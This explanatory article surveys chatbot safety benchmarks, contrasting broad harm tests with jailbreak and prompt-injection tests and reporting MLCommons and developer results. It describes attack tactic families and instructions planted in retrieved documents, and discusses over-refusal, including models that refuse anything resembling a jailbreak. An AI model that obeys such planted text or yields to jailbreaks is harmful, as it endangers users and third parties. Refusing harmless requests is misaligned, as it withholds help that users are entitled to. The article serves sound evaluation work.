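# Choosing a Safety Benchmark for a Chatbot: Broad Coverage, Attack Tests and the Reuse of Existing Datasets

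## What a chatbot safety benchmark contains and why there are so many

A safety benchmark is a standardised test of how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. The chatbots it tests run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text how to reply to users. A benchmark has a fixed set of prompts (the messages a user might type), a rule for judging the answers, and a score. Developers run safety benchmarks before they release a model. Organisations that want to offer a chatbot to the public can also run them, either to choose between products or to check one they have already built. Users can type anything, so a benchmark can only test a sample of possible prompts. Much of the difficulty in choosing a benchmark comes from differences in who selected the prompts and what they wanted to test.

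### The parts of a benchmark

A mild request such as "Write me a doctor's note so I can skip work on Friday" would be one prompt among perhaps several hundred in a benchmark.

The benchmark's builders classify each prompt using a taxonomy, which is an ordered list of harm categories with definitions. The doctor's note would probably go under fraud. Another team might have a separate category for forged documents, or might leave the request out as too trivial to test.

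A judge then labels each answer harmful or not. The judge can be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into classes) or another language model. It would label the answer harmful if the chatbot wrote the note on the letterhead of an invented clinic, and harmless if the chatbot declined and drafted a polite message asking the manager for a day off. Many answers fall in between, such as a blank template with a warning attached, so the builders need a written rule, and judges make mistakes even with one.

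The score is usually the violation rate, the share of answers that the judge labels harmful. If the judge labels 12 of 400 answers harmful, the violation rate is 3%. Some developers instead report the share not labeled harmful, here 97%, under names such as "harmless response rate" or "safe completion rate".

A chatbot that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero but would be useless. Many testers therefore add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "What does a doctor's note have to say before my employer will accept it?" Refusing such a prompt is called over-refusal, and its rate should be reported with the violation rate. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on test results from the AI developer Anthropic, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a violation rate of 0.22% on harmful requests and refused 0.23% of harmless ones. Claude Sonnet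 4.5 had refused 0.05% of harmless requests. The commentary calls the harmful-request test saturated, meaning that current models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them, and treats the refusal rate as more informative.

Prompts like the doctor's note are typical of a broad benchmark, which covers many harm categories, mostly in plain wording. An attack benchmark measures how well a chatbot holds up when users deliberately try to defeat its safeguards. Its builders start from a plainly worded request, the base prompt, and add a jailbreak, which is user input designed to get round the chatbot's safety limits. On attack prompts, the violation rate is usually called the attack success rate. It depends heavily on how many attempts the testers allow, so it is hard to interpret without that number. If a single attempt works 1% of the time and attempts are independent,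 the chance that at least one of 15 works is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%.

### The supply of datasets

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025), the first systematic review of open datasets for language-model safety, provides the best count of what exists. It covers 144 datasets that appeared between June 2018 and December 2024. A dataset is a collection of prompts, and it becomes a benchmark once someone adds a judge and a score, though many people use the two words interchangeably.

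Keyword searches combining terms such as "language model", "safety" and "dataset" returned thousands of results and still missed relevant work that never used the word "safety". Röttger and colleagues therefore put a first list of 44 datasets on a website in January 2024 and advertised it on Twitter and Reddit, and other researchers suggested 51 more. They then searched the publications behind those 95 for references to other datasets, and repeated this with each new find, which added the last 49. They accepted only text datasets that anyone can download from GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and data, and they left out tests of general ability. This method favours datasets that an online research community already knows and cites. Röttger and colleagues expect that they missed some, so the total of 144 is a minimum.

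They sorted the datasets by main purpose:

| Purpose | Datasets | What the datasets cover |
|---|---|---|
| Broad safety | 53 | Several aspects of safety at once |
| Bias | 33 | Unequal treatment of social groups |
| Narrow safety | 25 | One aspect only, such as physical safety or privacy |
| Value alignment | 23 | Ethical, moral or social behaviour |
| Other | 10 | Mainly data for moderation systems and from public competitions |

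Most of the 144 are recent. Nine date from 2020 or earlier, 16 from 2021 and 17 from 2022. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the annual number rose to 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024.

There are so many safety benchmarks partly because "safety" has no agreed definition, so each group of researchers wrote prompts for a different danger. The earliest datasets in the review tested gender bias, and 14 of the 25 published by the end of 2021 were about bias. Teams at Anthropic and Meta introduced broad safety tests in 2022. Narrower tests followed, and 13 datasets on jailbreaks appeared from August 2023 onward.

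The models also changed. Early language models completed sentences, so researchers tested them with sentence fragments or sentences with missing words. These older tests don't suit chatbots well, because chatbots need to be tested with questions and instructions.

Work on the 144 datasets is also spread across 156 institutions, 101 of which contributed to only one dataset. For 69 of the datasets, every author worked at a university or a non-profit organisation. Researchers can publish a paper more easily by creating a new dataset than by maintaining an old one, which probably increases the number of datasets, although many of the newest borrow prompts from earlier ones.

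Many of the 144 datasets are unsuitable for someone choosing a chatbot test. Researchers built 112 of them solely for evaluation, and only 88 consist of open-ended, chat-style prompts. English is the only language in 113, a serious gap for any service whose users write in other languages. A dataset's size doesn't indicate its quality or purpose. The smallest has 40 hand-written prompts about hate speech, and the largest has 21.5 million multiple-choice questions generated from a survey of people's values.

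A further weakness, which the totals don't show, is that very few prompts come from people using a chatbot in the ordinary way. Dataset creators wrote most of the hand-written prompts, and templates or language models produced many of the rest. Röttger and colleagues point out that the growing interest in jailbreaks may fit sophisticated attackers but miss vulnerable people who mean no harm. For example, a distressed user's badly phrased question about medication resembles neither a jailbreak nor a tidy one-line request for something forbidden.

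### How developers and benchmark builders used them

Developers used very little of this supply. The reviewers took the top 50 entries on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena leaderboard as of 25 July 2024. This public ranking is based on users' votes between pairs of answers. The entries came from 29 model releases, and for each release the reviewers checked the technical report, blog post or model card in which the developer announced it.

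Developers reported quantitative safety results for 16 of the 29 model releases. They reported none for the other 13, including the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the strongest model on the list. Eleven of the 16 reports relied at least partly on undisclosed data, and three of those (for Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3) used only undisclosed data. Outsiders cannot check results based on undisclosed data or run the same tests on competing products.

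Across the 29 releases, developers reported results on just 14 open datasets, six of which appeared only once. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, appeared in eight releases, and BBQ, which tests for social bias in question answering, appeared in six. The five most often reported datasets all date from 2020 or 2022, and two of them, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, use the old sentence-completion format. These counts cover only published results, which are all a buyer can see, though companies may run tests they don't publish.

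The reviewers also examined nine popular benchmarks, six for general ability and three for safety. Together they used 26 open safety datasets, 17 of which appeared in only one benchmark. Two safety tests can therefore share hardly any prompts, so a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

Röttger and colleagues looked at nine safety benchmarks in 2024 and concluded that none had a truly comprehensive scope. TrustLLM, which combines 11 open datasets, had the widest, covering harmful instructions, bias and values. It did not test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or for knowledge useful in making chemical weapons, both of which Eleuther AI included in its Evaluation Harness. The LLM Safety Leaderboard covered toxic text and harmful instructions but not over-refusal or social bias. Few chatbots need all of these tests, but a buyer still has to check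 what a benchmark covers, because its name is not a reliable guide.

### What developers report in 2026

The review's counts stop in 2024. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have published long system cards, which describe how they tested their new models. These cards give some idea of how testing has changed, though two companies cannot represent the 29 releases in the review.

The main results on harmful requests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) come from a private set called Production Benchmarks, which contains conversations representative of difficult cases in real use. OpenAI introduced the set because its earlier standard tests had become "relatively saturated", and it warns that error rates on these cases do not represent average traffic. It also plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, so the main results also cover over-refusal.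 OpenAI runs all these tests on the model without the finished product's additional safeguards.

To test for jailbreaks, OpenAI generated a fixed set of prompts with its own attacker models, which it instructed to get past earlier GPT models. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacker that hadn't been used to produce training data, a sensible precaution against a model that has merely learned the test. An undated copy of OpenAI's *Evaluations hub*, hosted outside the company's site, lists StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark, as one of two jailbreak tests. If the copy is accurate, OpenAI once used a public benchmark where the Astra card uses the company's own prompts.

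The card does include some public tests, such as HealthBench, OpenAI's own evaluation of health answers. After little more than a year, OpenAI considers HealthBench close to the limit of what it can measure in leading models, and recommends a newer version for clinical use, HealthBench Professional. Astra's length-adjusted score on the original was 58.3, against 57.0 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was wider on the newer version, 64.7 against 60.5.

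Gray Swan, an external specialist in attacks on AI systems, tested for prompt injection, which is input from a user or from outside content, such as a retrieved document, that makes a system depart from its instructions. It used 1,810 selected attacks, all hidden in outside content. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts are independent, as assumed earlier, that is about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. This conversion is rough because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

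Anthropic's practice is broadly similar. Its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates "violative" requests, which a model should not fulfil, from benign ones, with a harder version of each test. Anthropic also runs longer conversations and separate evaluations for child safety, self-harm and eating disorders. BBQ, the bias test that ranked second in the 2024 count, is the only public benchmark named in the headings of that part of the card. In July, Anthropic again reported results for both kinds of request, saying that Claude Opus 5 had high harmless response rates on harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Named benchmarks are easier to find in the company's work on hacking. Anthropic lists several for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but these measure what a model is able to do rather than how it answers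 the public.

These two developers now publish far more safety results than many leading developers did in 2024, and they regularly report over-refusal. They still depend on private prompts, which has some benefit because OpenAI can draw on real conversations of a kind that open datasets mostly lack. But private prompts also make results harder to compare. OpenAI cautions that scores from its older cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, judges and datasets keep changing.

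Anthropic's categories also change. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the appendix to the Claude Mythos Preview card, the company added a category for illegal and controlled substances and split self-harm from eating disorders. Such changes make one company's results hard to compare from one card to the next. Comparing results from two companies is even harder because their prompts and judges differ. Comparing products on equal terms requires giving them all the same prompts and using the same judge, which means finding a suitable public benchmark or assembling one.

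Anyone choosing a safety benchmark for a chatbot has to decide whether to test ordinary use, deliberate attacks or both, and which harm categories matter for the chatbot's users. They then decide how many prompts each category needs and whether to use an existing benchmark, combine older datasets or write new prompts. Finally, they decide who or what will judge the answers, and how low the violation rate has to be before the chatbot goes into service.

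## Deciding whether to test safety, security or both

AI safety research has mostly studied how chatbots go wrong in ordinary use, and AI security research how they go wrong under deliberate attack. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the fields by what they protect. Safety protects the outside world from the system, for example by keeping a chatbot from giving a user dangerous medical advice. Security protects the system from attackers, who may want to extract its training data, put it out of service or get past its safeguards. Older industries make a similar distinction. In aviation, maintenance standards and flight procedures count as safety, while passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors count as security.

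A safety tester and a security tester can judge the same answer differently. Critics of jailbreak research often argue that when a jailbroken chatbot explains how to build a bomb, the instructions are too naive to help anyone. A safety tester could accept this argument and record no harm, while a security tester would still record a failure because an attacker got past a safeguard. Qi and colleagues defend the security view by arguing that the same weakness will do more damage in a more powerful model.

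A product's documentation can use the word "safety" even if nobody tested the product against attacks. Some researchers treat security as a branch of safety, and others treat safety as a branch of security. Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both. When Qi and colleagues searched Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 models, they found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of those five uses was in a passage about attacks on the model.

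### Average rates and worst cases

Ordinary users don't look for a chatbot's weak points. Their messages follow roughly the same pattern from month to month, so a tester with a large enough sample can estimate how often the chatbot will fail. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages about medication. The 9,900 routine messages get a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, the 99 badly phrased ones get a harmful answer 2% of the time, and the last message has an odd wording that always gets a harmful answer. The expected number of harmful answers is 9.9 + 1.98 + 1, or about 13, so the average rate is about 0.13%.

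An attacker who discovers the odd wording can use it every time, so the failure rate for that person is 100%, however rarely other users type it. Fixing the fault would only lower the average rate from 0.13% to 0.12%, so a developer who watched only the average might never fix it.

Let p(x) be the share of messages of kind x, and h(x) the chance that the chatbot answers such a message harmfully. The average rate of harmful answers is the sum of p(x) × h(x) over all kinds of message. The worst case is the largest h(x) that an attacker can find, regardless of p(x). Safety researchers usually train a model to reduce its average error over a fixed collection of examples. Security researchers treat the problem as a minimax problem, in which the defender tries to minimise the greatest loss that an attacker can cause. They also judge defences more strictly, since a single working attack is often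 enough to discredit one.

A broad benchmark can use a fixed sample of prompts because it estimates how often a chatbot responds unsafely. An attack benchmark with a fixed list of attacks can find weaknesses but can't rule them out, because attackers keep changing their methods.

Average rates have limits in safety testing too. One harmful answer in a thousand may be tolerable for questions about copyright but not for questions about suicide, so testers need to read the individual failures in the most serious categories. The average also depends on the mix of prompts the benchmark's builders chose. A benchmark with equal numbers of prompts on self-harm and defamation gives the two equal weight, even if the chatbot's users ask about one much more often than the other.

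A safeguard that attackers can beat may still be worth having. Qi and colleagues make this point about alignment training, in which developers fine-tune a model to follow human values and decline harmful requests. This training reduces accidental harm, which is most of what an ordinary user needs from it, even though researchers have repeatedly got past it with jailbreaks and some critics conclude that it doesn't work. Earlier research on image recognition similarly found that a defence attackers had broken still helped with everyday problems such as poor image quality. A good score on plain prompts is therefore still meaningful when a model scores badly under attack.

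Improving one score can also worsen the other. Training a model on deliberately misleading inputs can make it harder to attack, but in several experiments this lowered accuracy on normal inputs. Similarly, a developer who tightens a chatbot's safeguards against jailbreaks could make it refuse harmless requests, and would miss this problem by running only the attack test.

### Four test cases

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. They define safety as avoiding unintended harm, even when the inputs, goals or training data are uncertain, and security as resisting intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

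They compare this with sending a message over a noisy line, where protection against accidents may be useless against an intelligent opponent. A checksum, a short code computed from the message, lets the recipient detect accidental corruption, but someone who changes the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender and recipient need a secret key.

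The two definitions usually agree, but not always:

| Case | What needs protecting (Qi and colleagues) | Whether anyone intends harm (Lin and colleagues) | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distressed user asks about self-harm | Safety | Safety | Plain prompts |
| A user asks in plain words for help with fraud | Safety | Unclear | Plain prompts |
| A user tries a jailbreak | Security, with possible harm to others | Security | Attack prompts |
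| A retrieved document contains a hidden instruction | Security, with possible harm to the user | Security | Prompt injection in outside content |

The distressed user is the clearest safety case, because nobody is attacking the system and any harm falls on the person asking. A chatbot that resists every known jailbreak can still answer this user badly. Testers need many messages from distressed users, worded as real people would word them, and need to measure the violation rate of the chatbot's answers.

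The plainly worded request for help with fraud is harder to classify. Under Qi and colleagues' distinction, it is mainly a safety matter, because the victim is outside the system and the usual remedy is alignment training. Lin and colleagues' definitions could support either classification. The user's malicious purpose suggests security, and Lin and colleagues' summary of chatbot risks lists intentional misuse, such as producing disinformation, under security. But the same summary lists "inherently harmful instructions" under safety, and a request that the chatbot can decline is hardly an attack on its data, algorithms or operations.

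A prompt's wording is a more practical basis for choosing a benchmark than the user's intent. A tester can see whether a prompt includes an attempt to get past the safeguards, but can't tell whether a con artist or a crime novelist typed it. A prompt without such an attempt belongs in a broad benchmark. AILuminate, a family of benchmarks from the non-profit industry association MLCommons, follows this approach. Its Safety benchmark scores the chatbot's answer regardless of the user's intent. The benchmark's prompts imitate both naive users and knowledgeable ones who ask for harmful content explicitly.

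Jailbreaks fall under security by either definition, although not everyone who tries them is a criminal. Qi and colleagues mention casual users who type hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and cite the 2016 failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. A tester can use the same attack prompts for criminals and casual users, because the chatbot receives the same text from both. The difference between them matters when estimating how much effort an attacker will make.

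Hidden instructions come from an attacker other than the user. For example, an innocent user might ask a chatbot to summarise a web page on which a stranger has planted text telling the chatbot to reveal the conversation. Jailbreak prompts don't test for this, because they come from the user. The tester has to supply documents containing planted instructions, as Gray Swan did in its test of GPT-6 Astra. Only chatbots that read more than what their users type, such as those that search the web or a document store, need this test.

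### Should misuse have a single score?

Some experts would object to dividing the tests this way, because misuse belongs to both safety and security. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines safety broadly enough to include preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" (quoted by Lin and colleagues). By that definition a successful jailbreak is a safety failure, and fraud harms its victim whether or not the fraudster needed a jailbreak.

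Qi and colleagues accept much of this, and their main example of a problem that needs both fields is malicious use. Alignment training can stop someone who makes a plain request and gives up when the chatbot refuses, but a determined attacker will look for a way round the refusal. If the attacker succeeds, the defeat of the safeguard is a security failure and the harm caused by the answer is a safety failure.

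Organisations can still manage safety and security together while scoring them separately. Both groups of researchers want them managed together, and one team can be responsible for both results. Merging the results into a single number would make that team's job harder. Suppose chatbot A has a violation rate of 2% on plain prompts and 30% under attack, while chatbot B has 16% on both. Both average 16%, but A is much better for distressed users who ask plain questions, and B resists attacks better. A's developer needs stronger defences against attacks, while B's developer needs to improve the answers to ordinary requests.

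Treating safety and security separately also makes it harder to forget one of them. In the United States, makers of medical devices already had to follow a risk-management process for safety, yet in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity too. Legislation followed in 2022.

The distinction may also have legal consequences for a company that offers a chatbot. According to Qi and colleagues, a US company that used no safeguards could be liable for the resulting harm. If it followed best practice and a user deliberately got past the safeguards, a court might find that the company hadn't caused the harm. They stress that the law is unsettled and that the industry has no agreed best practice against attacks. A company would still want to know which kind of failure its tests had found.

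### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons designed its Jailbreak Benchmark to measure both properties with the same prompts. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5, a draft released in October 2025. It has a text-only part and a smaller part that combines text with images. The text-only test has five steps:

1. The testers take 1,200 base prompts from a public AILuminate dataset. The prompts cover 12 harm categories, which MLCommons calls hazards.
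2. They send each base prompt to the chatbot unchanged. The judge, a language model, reads the prompt and the answer and labels the answer violating or non-violating.
3. An attack generator rewrites each base prompt using every attack tactic on the list. The tactics belong to broad families such as role-play, misdirection, encoding and translation.
4. The testers send the rewritten prompts to the same chatbot. The same judge labels the answers, with the original base prompt as context.
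5. The testers subtract one result from the other: Resilience Gap = safe rate without attack − safe rate under attack.

The safe rate is 100% minus the violation rate. In an example from MLCommons, a model's safe rate is 80% normally and 60% under attack, so its Resilience Gap is 20 percentage points.

Subtracting one score from the other measures the effect of the attack because so little else changes. Some of the difference might come from harder topics if the attacks used different base prompts, or from one judge's strictness if the plain and attacked prompts had different judges. Goel and colleagues therefore used the new judge for the plain prompts as well, instead of reusing scores from the AILuminate Safety benchmark. To keep the results comparable, they also avoided existing jailbreak datasets, which is a serious argument against combining datasets when the aim is to measure the effect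 of an attack.

In a calibration test, the shared judge missed 17.1% of violating answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of non-violating ones, which is one reason MLCommons called this version a draft.

#### Why it grades them separately

Goel and colleagues give two reasons for grading safety and jailbreak resistance separately. They observed that, for many AI systems, people often consider resistance to attacks separately from core alignment. They also point out that a system can be strong in one but not the other.

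Testers can use the benchmark to check how closely safety and attack resistance are connected, because they know which answers changed under attack. Attacks can make safe answers unsafe, but they can also make unsafe answers safe, for example when a disguised prompt confuses the chatbot or its form triggers a refusal. If 120 of 1,000 answers change from safe to unsafe and 100 change from unsafe to safe, the Resilience Gap is only 2 points, although 220 answers changed. Goel and colleagues interpret many changes in both directions as a sign that safety and attack resistance are fairly independent in that system.

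They also warn that the grades do not measure risk, because an attacker only has to succeed once. The score under attack averages all the tactics with equal weight. The two most effective tactics had a large effect on the results, and the least effective had almost none. Suppose two tactics work 60% of the time and 18 others work 5% of the time. The average attack success rate is 10.5%, but an attacker who knows which tactics work will succeed 60% of the time. Adding more weak tactics would lower the average without making the chatbot harder to attack.

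The Jailbreak Benchmark measures an average rate, but security calls for worst-case analysis. The benchmark is reasonable for comparing systems under the same known attacks, but a good grade does not guarantee that attackers will fail. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) comes closer to measuring the worst case by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably.

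#### How the grades work

AILuminate grades a system by comparing its violation rate with that of a reference system. For version 0.5, MLCommons chose the reference from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. MLCommons wanted a model that performed well and was small enough to run easily. The multiples in the table come from Goel and colleagues. The percentage limits come from MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the results page for the text-only test.

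| Grade | Violation rate compared with the reference | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fixed limit, independent of the reference | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to half | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 46.3% or more |

The 7.7% limit is half the reference system's rate, which implies that the reference system answered about 15.4% of the prompts unsafely. The same limits apply with and without attacks. "Good" means roughly as safe as a typical competitor. A system can earn it while answering more than one prompt in five unsafely, so a buyer still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

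For example, a system might give unsafe answers to 6% of the base prompts and 25% of the attack prompts. Its safety grade is Very Good, because 6% is below the 7.7% limit. Its jailbreak grade is Fair, because 25% is between 23.1% and 46.3%. The safe rate drops from 94% to 75%, so the Resilience Gap is 19 points.

Grades and gaps can give different impressions when a score is close to a grade boundary. A system that goes from 22% to 24% unsafe falls from Good to Fair with a gap of only 2 points, while one that goes from 24% to 45% stays at Fair with a gap of 21 points. Buyers should ask for both percentages as well as the grades.

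#### Results for 39 systems

MLCommons tested 39 open-weight systems and published the results without naming the systems. Goel and colleagues started from the 100 highest-ranked open models on a public leaderboard in August 2025, gave priority to those easiest to run, and skipped any that didn't work. Their sample was chosen for convenience and isn't representative, and it includes none of the leading commercial models available only through their developers' services.

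All 39 systems had a lower safe rate under attack than on plain prompts, and 35 also received a lower grade. Of those, 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two, five from Good to Poor and one from Very Good to Fair. Three systems earned Very Good on plain prompts, but none did better than Good under attack. No system was Excellent in either test.

Averaged over all the systems, the violation rate rose from 20.1% to 39.9%. The white paper gives safe rates for each harm category, and the table converts some of them into violation rates:

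| Harm category | Without attack | Under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.1% | 36.8% | 25.7 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 20.1% | 43.6% | 23.5 |
| Non-violent crimes | 17.7% | 40.0% | 22.3 |
| Specialised advice | 15.1% | 35.4% | 20.3 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 26.1% | 41.3% | 15.2 |
| Sexual content | 40.7% | 47.1% | 6.4 |
| All 12 categories | 20.1% | 39.9% | 19.8 |

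Goel and colleagues conclude that no small group of categories explains the overall drop, since the drops in 11 of the 12 are within six points of the average. Sexual content is the exception, with a small drop. The systems already gave unsafe answers to two in five of its prompts before any attack, so the small drop doesn't indicate strong safeguards.

Hate had the lowest violation rate on plain prompts and the largest increase under attack, so good behaviour on plain prompts about hate was a poor guide to behaviour under attack. Attacks also reduced the differences between categories. Violation rates on plain prompts ranged from 11.1% to 40.7%, a spread of about 30 points. Under attack, the spread was 13 points, and the lowest rate was 34.1%, for intellectual property.

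Suicide and self-harm had the second-highest violation rate on plain prompts, 26.1%, but the second-smallest Resilience Gap. The plain-prompt rate is the relevant figure here because a distressed user doesn't send a jailbreak. A team that looked only at Resilience Gaps would rank this category near the bottom of its concerns.

#### Version 1.0

MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, but it appeared in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The new version still tests each system with and without attacks and reports a Resilience Gap. It uses 264 base prompts, 24 for each of 11 harm categories, and 12 attacks. The analysis excludes one attack because the judge couldn't handle it properly.

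Across eight open-weight systems, the average violation rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap was 19.8 points in version 0.5, but the smaller gap doesn't show that chatbots have become harder to attack, because the systems, base prompts, attacks and judging rules all changed. Maple and colleagues also selected base prompts partly by how several systems responded to them, which could change the violation rate.

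The average gap was much larger for small models than for large ones. The three smallest, with up to 31 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), had an average gap of about 21 points. If the overall average counts all eight systems equally, the average for the five larger models must be close to zero. Maple and colleagues treat the effect of size as tentative because there are so few systems. A buyer considering a small model because it is cheap to run still has good reason to ask for attack results.

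Three of the larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. In version 0.5, no text-only system had done so. The models may have been robust, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten prompts. The judge or the generation settings could also have affected the result. The models may also have learned to recognise the typical form of a jailbreak and refused anything that resembled one, including harmless messages. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend reading safety and resilience scores alongside tests of capability. A public chatbot also needs an over-refusal test.

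The new results support scoring safety and security separately. In both versions, many systems that handled plain prompts reasonably well did much worse under attack, though in version 1.0 some did slightly better under attack. Maple and colleagues describe safety and jailbreak robustness as related but separate properties. Version 1.0 doesn't cover longer conversations or systems that use tools, so a chatbot that retrieves documents still needs a separate test for instructions hidden in those documents.

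Version 1.0 also does not include each system's results for individual harm categories, because their margins of error are not yet adequate. It gives each system an overall grade and Resilience Gap. A charity choosing a chatbot for young people could not use it to compare two models on self-harm, and would have to run the self-harm prompts itself.

Most public chatbots need both kinds of test, but the plain prompts should come first. Plain prompts reveal failures that any user can run into without attempting a jailbreak. They also provide the baseline for the attack test. If a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 40% of plain requests in a category, as the version 0.5 systems did for sexual content, an attacker hardly needs a jailbreak.

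## Choosing the harm categories and the number of prompts for each

A benchmark can reveal failures only in the harm categories it covers. Published taxonomies range from about ten categories to more than 300. A longer list makes testers less likely to overlook a harm, but it leaves fewer prompts for each category, so each category's result is less certain.

### Where the categories come from

*AIR-BENCH 2024* has the longest list. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) extracted risks by hand from eight government regulatory frameworks from the European Union, the United States and China, and from 16 policies from nine AI companies. They arranged the risks in four levels, from broadest to most specific, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. Hate speech, for example, is one of the 45, and hate speech about people's occupations is one of the 314.

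Language models drafted five to ten base prompts for each of the 314 categories, and people edited most of them two or three times. Zeng and colleagues then added versions in uncommon dialects and versions that appeal to an authority. This produced 5,694 prompts, about 18 per category.

A compliance team can trace each AIR-Bench category to a rule, which is useful if a regulator asks why the team tested for it. But some categories, such as disrupting social order, matter much more in some countries than in others, and Zeng and colleagues accept that safety requirements vary by jurisdiction and use.

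MLCommons relied on expert agreement to choose AILuminate's 12 hazards, after reviewing existing taxonomies and interviewing experts (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). Five hazards concern crime or weapons: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, and indiscriminate weapons. The other seven are hate, defamation, privacy, sexual content, intellectual property, suicide and self-harm, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law. A short list that many organisations accept makes products easier to compare, but it can lag behind events. Ghosh and colleagues say the benchmark still needs to add emerging hazards.

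Recorded incidents are a third possible source. For *RealHarm* (2025), Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues at the AI-testing company Giskard reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and the news. They kept 68 harmful conversations for which all or much of the wording was public, and derived ten hazard categories from them. Misinformation was the most common, at more than a third of the incidents. Some of the other categories, such as "interaction disconnect", in which the chatbot loses track of the conversation, and "brand damaging conduct", have no counterpart in AILuminate.

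Those unfamiliar categories appear because Le Jeune and colleagues looked for harm to the organisation running the chatbot. Damage to reputation was the main harm in almost 90% of cases, though they point out that public reports probably exaggerate its share. Harm to someone who follows bad medical advice at home, for example, seldom makes the news. A list based on incidents is therefore good evidence that the failures on it happen, but it may leave out others that also happen. The incidents support testing plain prompts before attacks, since Le Jeune and colleagues attributed 76% of them to flaws in the model and only 15% to deliberate abuse.

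*SORRY-Bench* (2024), which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, falls between these extremes with 44 categories. AIR-Bench has almost the same number at its third level, which Zeng and colleagues considered a reasonable compromise between detail and generality when they compared benchmarks.

### How the lists handle self-harm

| Taxonomy | Main source | Number of categories | Where self-harm belongs |
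|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Laws and company policies | 314 | Separate categories for cutting, eating disorders and suicide |
| AILuminate | Expert agreement | 12 | One category for suicide and self-harm |
| RealHarm | Reported incidents | 10 | Part of "vulnerable individual misguidance", along with missed signs of exploitation |

The separate categories in AIR-Bench revealed differences that a single score for self-harm or hate speech would have hidden. When Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models, the models generally refused requests about cutting less often than requests about eating disorders or suicide. All the models refused most requests for hate speech about age, but many had low refusal rates for hate speech about gender, occupation or genetic information.

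Merging categories can also make sense. The RealHarm category combines situations in which a chatbot should notice that a user is in danger and point to professional help. A developer might fix many failures in this category with one change, and would then learn little from separate scores.

The benchmarks also differ in what they count as a good answer. AIR-Bench gives full marks for any refusal, so a chatbot that replied "I can't help with that" to every prompt about self-harm would score 100% on those prompts. Le Jeune and colleagues count it as a failure if a chatbot doesn't direct a vulnerable user to professional help they need. A charity that compared only the category names would miss this difference.

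### Why one category can't stand in for another

The MLCommons violation rates on plain prompts varied by about 30 points across categories, so a chatbot that does well on fraud may not do well on self-harm. A shorter list of categories may therefore not be enough.

Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, found a wider range. He gave 20 commercial models 25 prompts in each of ten domains. The average share of safe answers was 95.7% for misinformation but only 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. The differences between models were smaller, with overall averages from 52.4% to 86.2%. Contreras works for Aymara, which sells the tool that wrote the prompts and scored the answers, and the paper presents the results as a demonstration of that tool.

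The prompts probably account for part of the range. Several misinformation prompts ask whether a well-known false claim is true, such as that the moon landing was staged, and most current models can answer that easily. The privacy policy is strict, since it forbids any help with impersonating a person without "explicit, verifiable consent". Contreras also gave the prompt generator extra instructions or examples in three domains to make the prompts harder. The figures are therefore better evidence that models did badly on these privacy prompts than that privacy is the hardest subject in general.

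*Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested how well assistants that work with images and sound as well as text understood what made a situation harmful. The stronger models did particularly well on privacy, while sexual and psychological harms were among the hardest for most models. Recognising a privacy problem is a different task from declining to impersonate someone, so this result and the earlier one can both be right. Together they show that a tester can't predict a category's difficulty from its name.

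Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on more than 120 models in *aiXamine* and also concluded that safe behaviour depends on the category. Privacy was almost unrelated to the other properties in their tests. GPT-5 ranked best overall and scored 3.8 points higher overall than its predecessor, but its privacy score was 21.7 points lower. A buyer who upgraded because of the overall score could have ended up with a chatbot that handled personal information worse.

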